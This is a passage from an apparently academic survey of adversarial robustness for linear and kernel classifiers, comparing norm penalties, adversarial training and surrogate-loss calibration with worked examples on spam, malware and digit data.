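| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 88.4% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |

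An ℓ∞ attacker can shift both features by 0.3. Each unit of weight on the second feature adds 0.2 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.3, so the best weight for that feature is zero. An ℓ1 attacker does best to shift only the feature with the larger weight, by the full 0.3. As long as the second weight is smaller than the first, raising it increases the average margin without letting the attacker subtract more, so the best weights are equal. Against ℓ2 attacks, the L2 penalty outperforms the ℓ∞ penalty by less than 0.1 points.

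The differences can be far larger with many features. Take two classifiers over 10,000 features, each with a weight vector of Euclidean length 1. The first has a single non-zero weight, so its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are both 1. The second has 10,000 weights of 0.01, so its ℓ1 norm is 100 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.01. An input with a score of 1 is at a distance of 1 from the first classifier's decision boundary under both attacks. Its distance from the second classifier's boundary is 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 100 in ℓ1.

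This comparison holds the score fixed, but the score may also grow with more informative features. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines on handwritten 3s and 7s at two resolutions, 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the low resolution and 31 at the high one to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool with tiny changes.

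If an attacker can change at most K features by at most 1 each, they can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which lies between the two norms. Lowering a score of 3 to zero may therefore take only one change if one weight is 3, but it takes at least 30 if no weight exceeds 0.1 in absolute value.

Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025), in *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, measured this trade-off on linear support vector machines by looking for the smallest change per feature when the attacker may alter only some of the features. On two artificial datasets with ten features, going from ten altered features to five raised the average change from 61% to 89% and from 42% to 65% of the input's largest entry. Perfectly even weights would have doubled it. The increase of about a half suggests that the five largest weights made up around two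 thirds of the total. (Their attack stops when the margin falls below 1 rather than 0, which affects the size of the changes but not this ratio.)

Another defence against many tiny changes alters the input rather than the penalty. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use the fact that a few coefficients in a suitable basis can describe most natural images, in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018). A filter in front of the classifier that discards the other coefficients also discards most of an ℓ∞ perturbation. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that, under a random model of the weights, this very probably cuts the effect of the attack to roughly K/N of what it was, where K is the number of coefficients kept and N is the number of dimensions. With 40 coefficients out of 784, that would be about 5%.

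### Early experiments on spam, malware and digits

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses linear support vector machines to test the idea of matching the penalty to the attack. It compares the L1, L2 and ℓ∞ penalties, the elastic net and a new "octagonal" penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞. The L1 part of the octagonal penalty produces zero weights, which save memory and computing time, and the ℓ∞ part evens out the remaining weights.

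Their spam data recorded whether each of 200 words appeared in a message, and the attacker could add or remove words. Their malware data counted how often each of 114 keywords appeared in a PDF file, and the attacker could only add keywords because removing one might break the malicious code. Each experiment used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, half of them for training, and assumed the attacker knew the classifier completely.

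The machine with the ℓ∞ penalty kept its detection performance best on both datasets as the number of changes grew. The octagonal penalty gave sparser weights but was somewhat less secure. Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), gives figures for the same comparison. Evenness is ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), where d is the number of features, and it reaches 100% when all weights have the same absolute value. The last two columns show the result of attacks meant to get one handwritten 9 classified as an 8.

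| Penalty | Zero weights, PDF / spam | Evenness, PDF / spam | Digit after ℓ1 attack | Digit after ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0% / 0% | 47% / 37% | Misclassified | Correct |
| ℓ∞ | 0% / 4% | 100% / 96% | Correct | Misclassified |
| L1 | 91% / 86% | 2% / 4% | Misclassified | Misclassified |
| Elastic net | 55% / 67% | 13% / 6% | Misclassified | Correct |
| Octagonal | 69% / 12% | 29% / 88% | Correct | Misclassified |

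The ℓ1 attack had a budget of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The ℓ2 attack had a budget of 250, or about 9 levels per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly. The results fit the theory, but they concern a single image. The thesis also gives each machine's score for the altered digit, but the scores are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

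A classifier with more even weights is not always harder to evade. On the PDF data, the octagonal machine was harder to evade than the L2 machine, although its weights were less even. The attacker could only add keywords, so only the negative weights helped them, whereas evenness is measured over all the weights. Demontis and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty with a criterion that rewarded even and sparse weights as well as accuracy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the tuning.

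Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, also proposed weighting errors on legitimate and malicious examples differently. In the experiments in Russu's thesis, which used 5,000 emails and 1,000 digits, the ℓ∞ penalty was again much more secure against ℓ1 attacks, and the L2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks. Weighting the errors differently helped only slightly. It mostly shifts the boundary away from the malicious class, and measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, 1% in this experiment, largely undoes that shift.

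### Later tests on Android malware

Researchers working on Android malware adopted the idea of even weights. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* describes how a sparse attack evaded Drebin, a malware detector based on a linear support vector machine, by adding only a few features.

The same 2020 paper describes the countermeasure, Sec-SVM, which keeps the hinge loss and the L2 penalty but adds a lower and an upper bound on each weight. These bounds directly cap the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, so the attacker has to change more features.

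*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) tested Sec-SVM with attacks that modify real apps without breaking them. Sec-SVM detected unmodified malware somewhat less well than an ordinary SVM, and evading it took more feature changes. But the modifications to the apps differed little between the two. One likely reason is that a single block of added code can change many features at once. The paper concludes that counting feature changes overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM. The distance formula still holds in such a case, but the norm no longer measures the attacker's effort, so a penalty matched to that norm may offer little protection.

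### Kernel machines

A kernel classifier has no single dual norm, because its score is not linear in the input. The penalty still gives a lower bound on the distance, however. Moving an input from x to x + δ changes the score by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ) in the transformed space. For the Gaussian kernel, the square of that distance is 2 − 2 exp(−‖δ‖²/σ²), which is never more than 2‖δ‖²/σ². The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is therefore at least

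σ|score| / (√2 ‖w‖)

For instance, with a score of 1, ‖w‖ = 5 and σ = 10, no perturbation smaller than 1.41 can flip the classification, though the smallest one that does may be much larger. As in the linear case, multiplying all the coefficients by a constant leaves the bound unchanged.

Russu recommends a Gaussian kernel against ℓ2 attacks and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖₁), against ℓ1 attacks. The derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared Euclidean distances, for which it does not hold. For example, two steps of length 1 in the same direction give a squared distance of 4, not 2. The derivation also uses a lower bound on the kernel values of legitimate training points where it needs an upper bound. The recommendation may still be sensible, but the thesis's kernel experiment does not test it, because all the classifiers in it use a Laplacian kernel. On PDF malware with 5,000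 training files, the classifiers with unequal error costs or a different γ for each class withstood ℓ1 attacks better than the standard one, and unequal costs worked best.

The thesis also describes a weakness of classifiers with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels that linear classifiers do not share. Far from all training data, the kernel values approach zero, so the score approaches the offset b. If b is negative, the classifier labels any file far enough from the training data as legitimate, and an attacker can succeed by moving away from known malware without imitating legitimate files. If b is positive, the region classified as legitimate surrounds the legitimate training data, and the attacker has to enter it.

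Kernel width appears to matter a great deal, but part of this effect comes from weak attacks. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, attacked Gaussian-kernel machines by following the gradient of the score for up to 30 steps. Their attempts to turn 3s into 4s succeeded 100% of the time at σ = 10, 53% at σ ≈ 4.5 and 5% at σ ≈ 1.4. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 99% throughout. The parameter C affected the success rate much less than the width did.

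With a narrow kernel, the score is almost flat between the training points, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. Han and Rubinstein then tried a different attack on machines that distinguish all ten digits. It lowers the ratio between the current class's score and the runner-up's, rather than only the current class's score. Against machines with σ ≈ 1.4, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, slightly less than the 20 or so that the same attack needed against linear machines, so the narrow kernel had made the boundary harder to find without moving it further away. The low success rates for 3s and 4s may be misleading in the same way, but the new attack cannot be used to check this because it does not work with two classes.

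The results for linear machines support the claim that a stronger penalty increases the distance. In all six two-digit tests, the attack needed smaller changes at C = 5,000 than at C = 1,000, where the penalty is stronger. For turning 4s into 3s, the average ℓ1 change fell from 32.8 to 25.9. With ten digits, it fell from about 28 at C = 1,000 to about 18 at C = 20,000, but the improved attack needed only about 20 at C = 1,000. Much of the difference in the ten-digit test may therefore come from the weaker attack.

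### When robustness costs accuracy

A designer can remove some vulnerability to evasion without losing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin's 2016 paper identifies this vulnerability by comparison with a reference classifier, the one with the smallest angle to the difference of the class means among all linear classifiers with the lowest achievable error rate. Any classifier with a larger angle is needlessly vulnerable, because the reference classifier is at least as accurate and harder to evade. On the 3s and 7s, they count the support vector machines with C of 0.1 or more as needlessly vulnerable.

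They also produced an extreme case by whitening the images, which means rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but changing images by around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance was enough to make it misclassify them. Whitening had magnified directions in which the images hardly vary, some of them numerical noise, and the penalty treated these the same as useful ones. As a remedy, they mention leaving directions below some minimum variance unscaled, which would address the cause more directly than a larger λ.

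Some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable when an informative feature separates the classes by less than the attacker can change. In the two-feature example, the second feature's class means lie 0.2 on either side of the midpoint, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 can push a typical input past the midpoint. A classifier that relies on this feature is accurate on clean data but fails under attack. Varying λ produces every direction between the most accurate one and the difference of the class means, so no other linear classifier with the same offset offers a better trade-off. Raising robust accuracy from 33% to 78% requires lowering clean accuracy from 98.7% to 87.8%. More training data would not help, since the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

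A very strong penalty can also reduce accuracy without improving robustness. In their 2018 experiments, Tanay and Griffin trained machines with 81 values of λ for every pair of digits, using 3,000 images of each digit. The average distance to the boundary was largest at the highest values of λ, but test error was lowest at intermediate values. For 1s and 8s, the strongest penalty led to very high training and test errors because it misplaced the offset. Changing the offset does not affect the average distance when the classes are balanced, because moving the boundary towards one class takes it equally far from the other. A designer choosing λ for robustness should therefore measure robust accuracy at the expected ε, rather than the average distance or the angle.

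## When a penalty is the same as training against perturbed inputs

For a linear classifier, training against perturbed inputs has much the same effect as adding a penalty, and sometimes exactly the same. The effect depends on how much the imagined attacker may change the inputs and on the slope of the loss.

### One budget for the whole training set

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an exact equivalence for the hinge loss. Suppose an attacker sees the weights and may then move the training inputs, provided that the distances add up to no more than a budget B. If no linear classifier gets every training email right, then for every w and b

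max Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ′) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + B‖w‖∗

Here mᵢ′ is the margin after the move, the maximum is over all moves within the budget, and ‖w‖∗ is the dual of the norm that measures the moves. A support vector machine with a norm penalty therefore minimises the largest total hinge loss that this attacker could cause, even though its training inputs are not perturbed.

The first half of the proof gives an upper bound on the increase in total loss. Moving an email by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖w‖∗. The slope of the hinge loss is never steeper than −1, so the loss on that email rises by at most d‖w‖∗. The distances add up to at most B, so the total loss rises by at most B‖w‖∗.

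The second half shows that the attacker can reach this limit. Because the data are not separable, every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one training email. That email's margin is below 1, so any further drop in its margin raises its hinge loss by the same amount. By using the whole budget on this email, the attacker raises the total loss by exactly B‖w‖∗.

Suppose the two-word filter, whose weights (3, −4) have length 5, has three training emails with margins of 3, 0.5 and −3. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 4, for a total of 4.5. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can raise the total to 9.5 by moving the second email, the third, or both. Using the whole budget on the first email would raise the total to only 7.5, because the first 0.4 would lower that email's margin from 3 to 1 without adding any loss.

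On separable data the second half of the proof can fail, because all the margins may exceed 1. If some separating boundary lies further than B from every training email, a classifier with that boundary and large enough weights has a worst-case loss of zero. Minimising the worst-case loss then doesn't favour one such boundary over another, whereas the penalty still favours a large distance to the nearest emails. The first half of the proof also holds on separable data, so the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

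The theorem uses the norm itself, while support vector machines usually penalise its square. Xu and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent if the trade-off parameter is adjusted. For the L2 norm, matching their gradients at the trained weights gives B = λn‖w‖. With 1,000 emails, λ = 0.01 and trained weights of length 5, the budget is 50, or 0.05 per email on average.

### A separate radius for every input

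Adversarial training assumes a different attacker, who may move every input by up to ε. For a linear classifier and a loss that never increases with the margin, the worst move is the one that lowers the margin most. Adversarial training therefore replaces each margin m with m − ε‖w‖∗ and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives this for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, where the dual norm is ℓ1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for convex losses. The formula also explains the earlier advice to match the penalty to the attack, since the dual of the attacker's norm appears in the objective automatically.

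The two attackers differ greatly in strength. A shared budget of 10 over 1,000 emails averages 0.01 per email. A separate limit of ε = 0.1 for each email allows a total of 100. To cover every move possible under the shared budget, each email would need a limit of 10, which allows a total of 10,000. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits too conservative for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to push every example in the worst direction at once. Spammers evading a filter do exactly that, however, because each works on their own email and shares no budget with the others.

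The position of ε‖w‖∗ inside the loss also matters. The table gives the increase in loss when the filter's weights have length 5 and ε = 0.1, which lowers each margin by 0.5.

| Margin before the attack | Hinge | Logistic | Squared | Penalty of ε‖w‖ added outside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 4.25 | 0.5 |

Under the hinge loss, adversarial training is identical to adding ε‖w‖∗ to the loss as long as no margin exceeds 1. Emails far enough on the correct side contribute nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues note that under the logistic loss, the adversarial penalty also fades once the classifier is confident, while an ordinary L1 penalty stays at full strength. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and an L2 penalty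 as rescaling the loss.

The squared loss does not fit the formula because it rises again beyond a margin of 1. With labels of ±1, the result of Ribeiro and colleagues for this loss becomes (|1 − m| + ε‖w‖∗)². If ε‖w‖∗ is 0.5, the worst perturbation of a spam email with a margin of 3 raises the margin to 3.5. Adversarial training with the squared loss therefore guards partly against perturbations that make obvious spam look even more like spam, which do not help an attacker evade the classifier.

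Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derive the same formulas for the hinge and logistic losses. They describe their hinge result as equivalent to Xu and colleagues' theorem, but this overlooks the difference between the budgets. For a small radius, they approximate the logistic case by adding a penalty for each example, equal to ε‖w‖∗ times the steepness of the loss. They consider this close to ordinary regularisation when the steepness is close to 1, which happens only for badly misclassified examples. At a margin of 3 the steepness is 0.05, so a penalty of ε‖w‖∗ would be far too strong for a classifier that gets most of its training data right.

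Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem with a neural network for handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with a radius of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve the results. Part of the gap arises because the network has several layers, and a penalty on the weights overestimates the attacker's effect even more in such a network than in a linear classifier.

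### Which λ corresponds to which radius

In the two-feature example, adversarial training and an L2 penalty lead to the same set of boundaries. Each class has a normal distribution, so under the exponential loss the average after an ℓ2 attack is exp(−w·μ + ε‖w‖ + ½wᵀΣw). Setting the gradient of the exponent to zero gives

(Σ + (ε/‖w‖) I) w = μ

Apart from the length of w, this is the solution for the squared loss with λ = ε/‖w‖. Solving the equation gives a λ of about 0.3 for ε = 0.3 and about 0.01 for ε = 0.1. These are the values at which robust accuracy peaked in the previous section. Tripling the radius here multiplies the matching λ by about 30, so there is no fixed conversion between the two.

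A designer who already knew the best λ would gain nothing from adversarial training here. Its advantage is that the designer can specify the attack radius and let the optimiser find the corresponding boundary. The exact match depends on the normal distributions, and real word counts are not normally distributed.

If the radius ε is too large, training sets all the weights to zero. With balanced classes and a convex, decreasing loss, this happens once ε reaches half the distance between the class means, because the attacker could then move both means to the midpoint. In the two-feature example, it happens at ε = 1.02. The usual L2 penalty doesn't set all the weights to zero at any finite λ.

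### What the theorem promises against evasion

The equivalence gives some protection against an evader who can change every input. By the first half of the proof, the average hinge loss after an attack of radius ε is at most the ordinary average plus ε‖w‖∗. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this sum is also an upper bound on the robust error over the training set.

But the bound is often too loose to be useful. Take a support vector machine trained on 1,000 emails, with an average hinge loss of 0.1 and weights of length 5. A shared budget of 10 adds 0.05 to the loss, which guarantees that the attacker can cause at most 15% of the training emails to be misclassified. If each email has its own budget of ε = 0.1 instead, the bound adds 0.5 and the guarantee weakens to 60%. The true robust error may be much lower, because the bound adds the full 0.5 even for emails that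 the attacker cannot move near the decision boundary.

A low worst-case loss under a shared budget doesn't imply low robust error either. If all 1,000 emails lie 0.1 from the boundary on the correct side, an attacker with a total budget of 10 can bring at most 100 of them to the boundary. An evader who can move each email just over 0.1 gets all of them misclassified. To prepare for the evader using the theorem, the designer would have to set B to at least 100, which would also penalise the weights for emails that are already safe. Adversarial training avoids this extra penalty.

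The bound applies to perturbed copies of the training emails, while an evader perturbs new ones. Xu and colleagues extend the bound to ordinary test data by treating each test input as a slightly perturbed training input. An attack adds to that perturbation, so a budget just large enough for normal variation does not also cover the attack.

The attacker in the theorem moves the training inputs after seeing the weights, whereas a poisoner acts before training, so the theorem does not model poisoning directly. But if someone has already moved the training inputs by a total of at most B, the penalised loss on the altered data is an upper bound on the classifier's total hinge loss on the original data. This bound does not cover inserted emails or flipped labels.

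Xu and colleagues also propose using the equivalence to choose a penalty. They would split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and use the direction and size of their differences to pick the norm and the budget. An L2 penalty assumes that disturbances are equally large in every direction. On their account, normalising the features assumes larger disturbances in features that vary more. That assumption may suit measurement noise, but an attacker can choose to change the features that vary least. This is why whitening made the digit classifier in the previous section so easy to fool.

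### Moving a distribution instead of points

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) derives an exact penalty without requiring non-separable data. The attacker can replace the training set with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of it. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the attacker cannot change labels, the worst-case average logistic loss is the average loss on the training set plus r‖w‖∗.

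The radius r corresponds to B/n, but the attacker can also split an email and move only part of its weight, which makes the result exact. The logistic slope approaches −1 only at very negative margins, so the attacker raises the loss most by moving a tiny part of the data very far. If r = 0.01 and the weights have length 5, the penalty is 0.05. Moving one email in 1,000 with a margin of 3 by a distance of 10 adds about 0.047 to the average loss. Moving a tenth of that email's weight by 100 adds about 0.0497. The added loss approaches the penalty as the fraction shrinks and the distance grows.

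Such an attacker is not much like a spammer, who has to keep every message close to the original. With both the logistic loss and the hinge loss, the penalty is exact because the attacker can concentrate the budget where the loss is steepest. An exact penalty is therefore no better justified as a defence against evasion for the logistic loss than for the hinge loss.

The method can also allow for wrong labels. Suppose flipping a label uses κ of the attacker's budget. A flip raises the logistic loss on an email by exactly its margin m, while moving the email raises the loss by at most ‖w‖∗ per unit of distance, so flipping the label uses the budget better when the email lies further than κ from the boundary. Allowing flips adds a term to the objective that discourages very large margins. Ordinary penalised logistic regression corresponds to an infinite κ, which rules out flips, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh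 and colleagues doubt that labels are reliable enough to justify this in most applications.

They also show how to choose r so that the worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the expected loss on new data from the same source. For large training sets, this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 200 words as features, halving the radius would take 2²⁰⁰ times as many emails. A follow-up, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017), extends the approach to other losses and to kernels, and derives better guarantees by limiting the size of the weights.

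### When no penalty gives the same classifier

Adversarial training and penalties can also give different solutions. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) examines when this happens in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Its results are relevant here because a ridge classifier is a regression on labels of ±1.

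When each example can be perturbed separately by up to ε, training against the worst case is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error. A perturbation can raise any absolute error by ε‖w‖∗, so every example adds the same amount to the sum. If the loss is the square root of the summed squared errors, the increase depends on how large the errors already are, and the equivalence fails. For this loss, if an attacker can change every entry of the data by up to ε, the worst-case loss lies between the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁ and the ordinary loss plus √n ε‖w‖₁. With n = 1,000 examples, the second penalty is about 32 times the first.

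Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that, where the equivalence fails, the two methods may share no solution at any strength. Tuning λ by cross-validation could not then recover the adversarially trained solution, however fine the grid.

A single training example shows how an L2 penalty and adversarial training can give different solutions under the squared loss. Suppose the input has length 1, the label is +1, there is no offset, and the score is a. With an L2 penalty, the optimiser minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so the score shrinks smoothly as λ grows. In adversarial training, it minimises (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², which gives a = 1 for every ε below 1 and a = 0 for every ε above 1.

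Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training with a radius up to some threshold fits every label exactly and gives the solution with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression reaches the smallest-norm solution only as λ goes to zero. A small radius therefore does not stop this kind of classifier from fitting mislabelled emails, while even a small L2 penalty has some effect. In their experiments, the best training radius did not always match the attack radius at test time.

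Adversarial training and penalised regression can give similar results when the model neither fits the training data exactly nor has all its weights at zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which is squared-loss regression with an L1 penalty. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave coefficients similar to those of ridge regression, except that they reached zero at a large attack radius.

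### A penalty that adapts to the noise

Under the squared loss, the strength of the penalty implied by adversarial training depends on how noisy the data are. Writing e for the absolute error on an example, the average of (e + ε‖w‖∗)² is

average of e² + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (average of e) + ε²‖w‖∗²

The middle term acts like a norm penalty with a coefficient of 2ε times the average error, so the coefficient doubles if noise doubles the errors. With the lasso, the designer has to make that adjustment by choosing a larger λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for ℓ∞ adversarial training in which the required radius does not depend on the noise level.

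A default radius can therefore replace cross-validation when the aim is accuracy on clean data. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) tested this by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. The model trained with the default radius explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a cross-validated lasso. Their specialised solver finished in under five minutes, whereas a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day.

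With the hinge or logistic loss, the implied penalty adapts less. It is roughly ε‖w‖∗ times the average steepness of the loss, which also rises when more examples are misclassified but cannot exceed 1.

With a kernel, finding the worst perturbation of an input is generally intractable, so Xu and colleagues let the attacker perturb the transformed inputs φ(x) instead. Their theorem then carries over, but a Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct inputs, and only the upper bound holds for separable data.

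*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea with a separate radius δ for each transformed input. Under the squared loss, the worst case is (e + δ‖w‖)², with the norm taken in the transformed space, so the penalty adapts to the noise as before. By contrast, kernel ridge regression needs a λ that depends on the noise-to-signal ratio to achieve a comparable error bound.

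This attacker is at least as strong as one who changes the original input within a corresponding radius. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, a radius of δ in the transformed space covers every input perturbation up to σ√ln(2/(2 − δ²)), or about 0.07σ for δ = 0.1. (The paper's table has δ in place of δ², which gives about 0.23σ and overstates the protection.) The attacker may also move φ(x) to points that correspond to no input, so the method can be more conservative than necessary.

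Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset about shellfish. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, which is negative when predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. Both attacks had a radius of 0.1.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
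| Transformed inputs perturbed, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Transformed inputs perturbed, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Original inputs perturbed, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training with the default radius matched ridge regression on clean data and did much better under attack, so cross-validation had chosen a ridge solution that was needlessly vulnerable. Raising the radius to δ = 0.1 gave more protection against the ℓ∞ attack but reduced R² on clean data by a third.

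Perturbing the original inputs helped surprisingly little, given that the test used the same attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their own formulation is easier to optimise. The weak result may therefore be due more to a poorly solved training problem than to input perturbations themselves. They leave classification to future work, so it remains open whether kernel classifiers would benefit as much.

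## Which loss functions stay reliable when test inputs are attacked

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss within the attack radius, but the designer wants few errors. Minimising an ordinary convex loss also minimises the error rate on clean inputs, at least with unlimited data and a classifier that can take any shape, but there is no such general guarantee for the error rate under attack. Whether the missing guarantee matters in practice depends largely on how many inputs remain ambiguous after the attack.

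### Calibration and consistency

A loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value always drives the error rate to its lowest possible value too. The average loss and the error rate are both measured over the true distribution of emails, not a training set. Calibration is the same property at a single input, where only the probability of each label matters.

Suppose 70% of the emails with certain word counts are spam. The filter makes the fewest errors by calling them all spam, which is wrong 30% of the time. The average hinge loss on these emails is lowest at a score of 1, and the average logistic loss is lowest at ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Both scores are positive, so minimising either loss leads the filter to correctly choose spam. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, restate the general rule that a convex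 loss is calibrated for clean error exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and slopes downwards there. The hinge, logistic, squared and exponential losses all qualify.

If a classifier can take any shape, its score can be optimal at each input separately, and calibration then implies consistency. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) traces this result to three papers from 2004 to 2007. With a linear classifier, improving the score at one input can worsen it at another, so the guarantee can fail even without an attacker. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 proof by Ben-David and colleagues that minimising a convex loss over linear classifiers can give an error close to 100% when another linear classifier has an error close to zero.

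### Why convex losses can fail under attack

Take a linear classifier with weights of length 1, so that the size of a score is the distance to the boundary. An ℓ2 attacker with radius γ can then flip any input whose score is within γ of zero. (For weights of another length, γ stands for ε‖w‖.)

Suppose the attacker can shift the score s by up to γ = 0.5, and an input is equally likely to be spam or legitimate mail. If s lies outside the band from −0.5 to 0.5, the attacker cannot change the predicted label, so the classifier is right about one label and wrong about the other, and the error is ½. If s lies inside the band, the attacker can get both spam and legitimate mail misclassified, so the error is 1. Scores outside the band therefore minimise the error.

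For a score s, the average loss at this input is ½ℓ(s) + ½ℓ(−s). If the loss is convex, this average is at least ℓ(0), the loss at the midpoint of s and −s. A score of zero therefore minimises the average loss, although it has the highest possible robust error.

| Loss | Average loss at s = 0 (error 1) | Average loss at s = 1 (error ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Squared | 1 | 2 |
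| Exponential | 1 | 1.54 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid shifted right by 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Ramp, min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the hinge loss, all scores between −1 and 1 tie for the lowest expected loss, so minimising it may leave the score inside the band. The other three convex losses have their only minimum at zero. Bao and colleagues use this argument to prove that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error over linear classifiers with weights of length 1.

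Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem, because for these classifiers it replaces the margin m with m − γ, which shifts the loss to the right but leaves it convex. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for the worst-case convex loss over broader families of classifiers, including neural networks with one hidden layer.

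Some papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that convex losses would then fail even without an attacker, since a score of zero would have an error of 1 whenever both labels are equally likely. They assign zero to one of the classes instead. The example above doesn't depend on this choice, because the attacker can move the input to either side of the boundary.

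### Linear classifiers

Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibrated losses were also consistent for linear classifiers, but withdrew the claim in a corrected version after Awasthi and colleagues disproved it. Without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss that depends only on the margin, convex or not, is consistent for linear classifiers with weights of length 1. The proof uses points on a disc that are labelled by a linear classifier, after which some labels are flipped with probabilities that vary across the disc. The original classifier remains the best one under attack, but minimising the loss leads to a different one.

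Awasthi and colleagues also give conditions under which a calibrated loss is consistent. The family must contain a classifier with zero robust error, and it must contain a classifier whose average loss is the lowest that any classifier, in the family or outside it, could achieve.

They show why the second condition matters with an example in which each class lies on a vertical line segment, one 0.109 to the right of the centre and the other 0.109 to the left. The positive class runs upwards from the horizontal axis and the negative class runs downwards. A vertical boundary classifies every point correctly even under attacks of radius 0.1, but minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss gave a robust error of between 7% and 8%. A steeper ramp loss, which a linear classifier could reduce to zero on these data, gave no errors.

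This happens because no score here can exceed 1 in absolute value, and the first four losses are linear or nearly linear over that range, so minimising them comes close to maximising the average margin. The hinge loss gave a weight vector that points exactly along the difference between the class means, about 78° from the best direction. A very strong L2 penalty gives the same direction. In the two-feature example, that direction withstood attacks much better than the unpenalised one, but here it causes the errors.

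### When convex losses are consistent after all

The results are more favourable for classifiers that can take any shape. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss calibrated for clean error is also consistent for robust error, including the usual convex losses. This does not contradict the line-segment experiment, because the classifier there had to be linear with weights of length 1.

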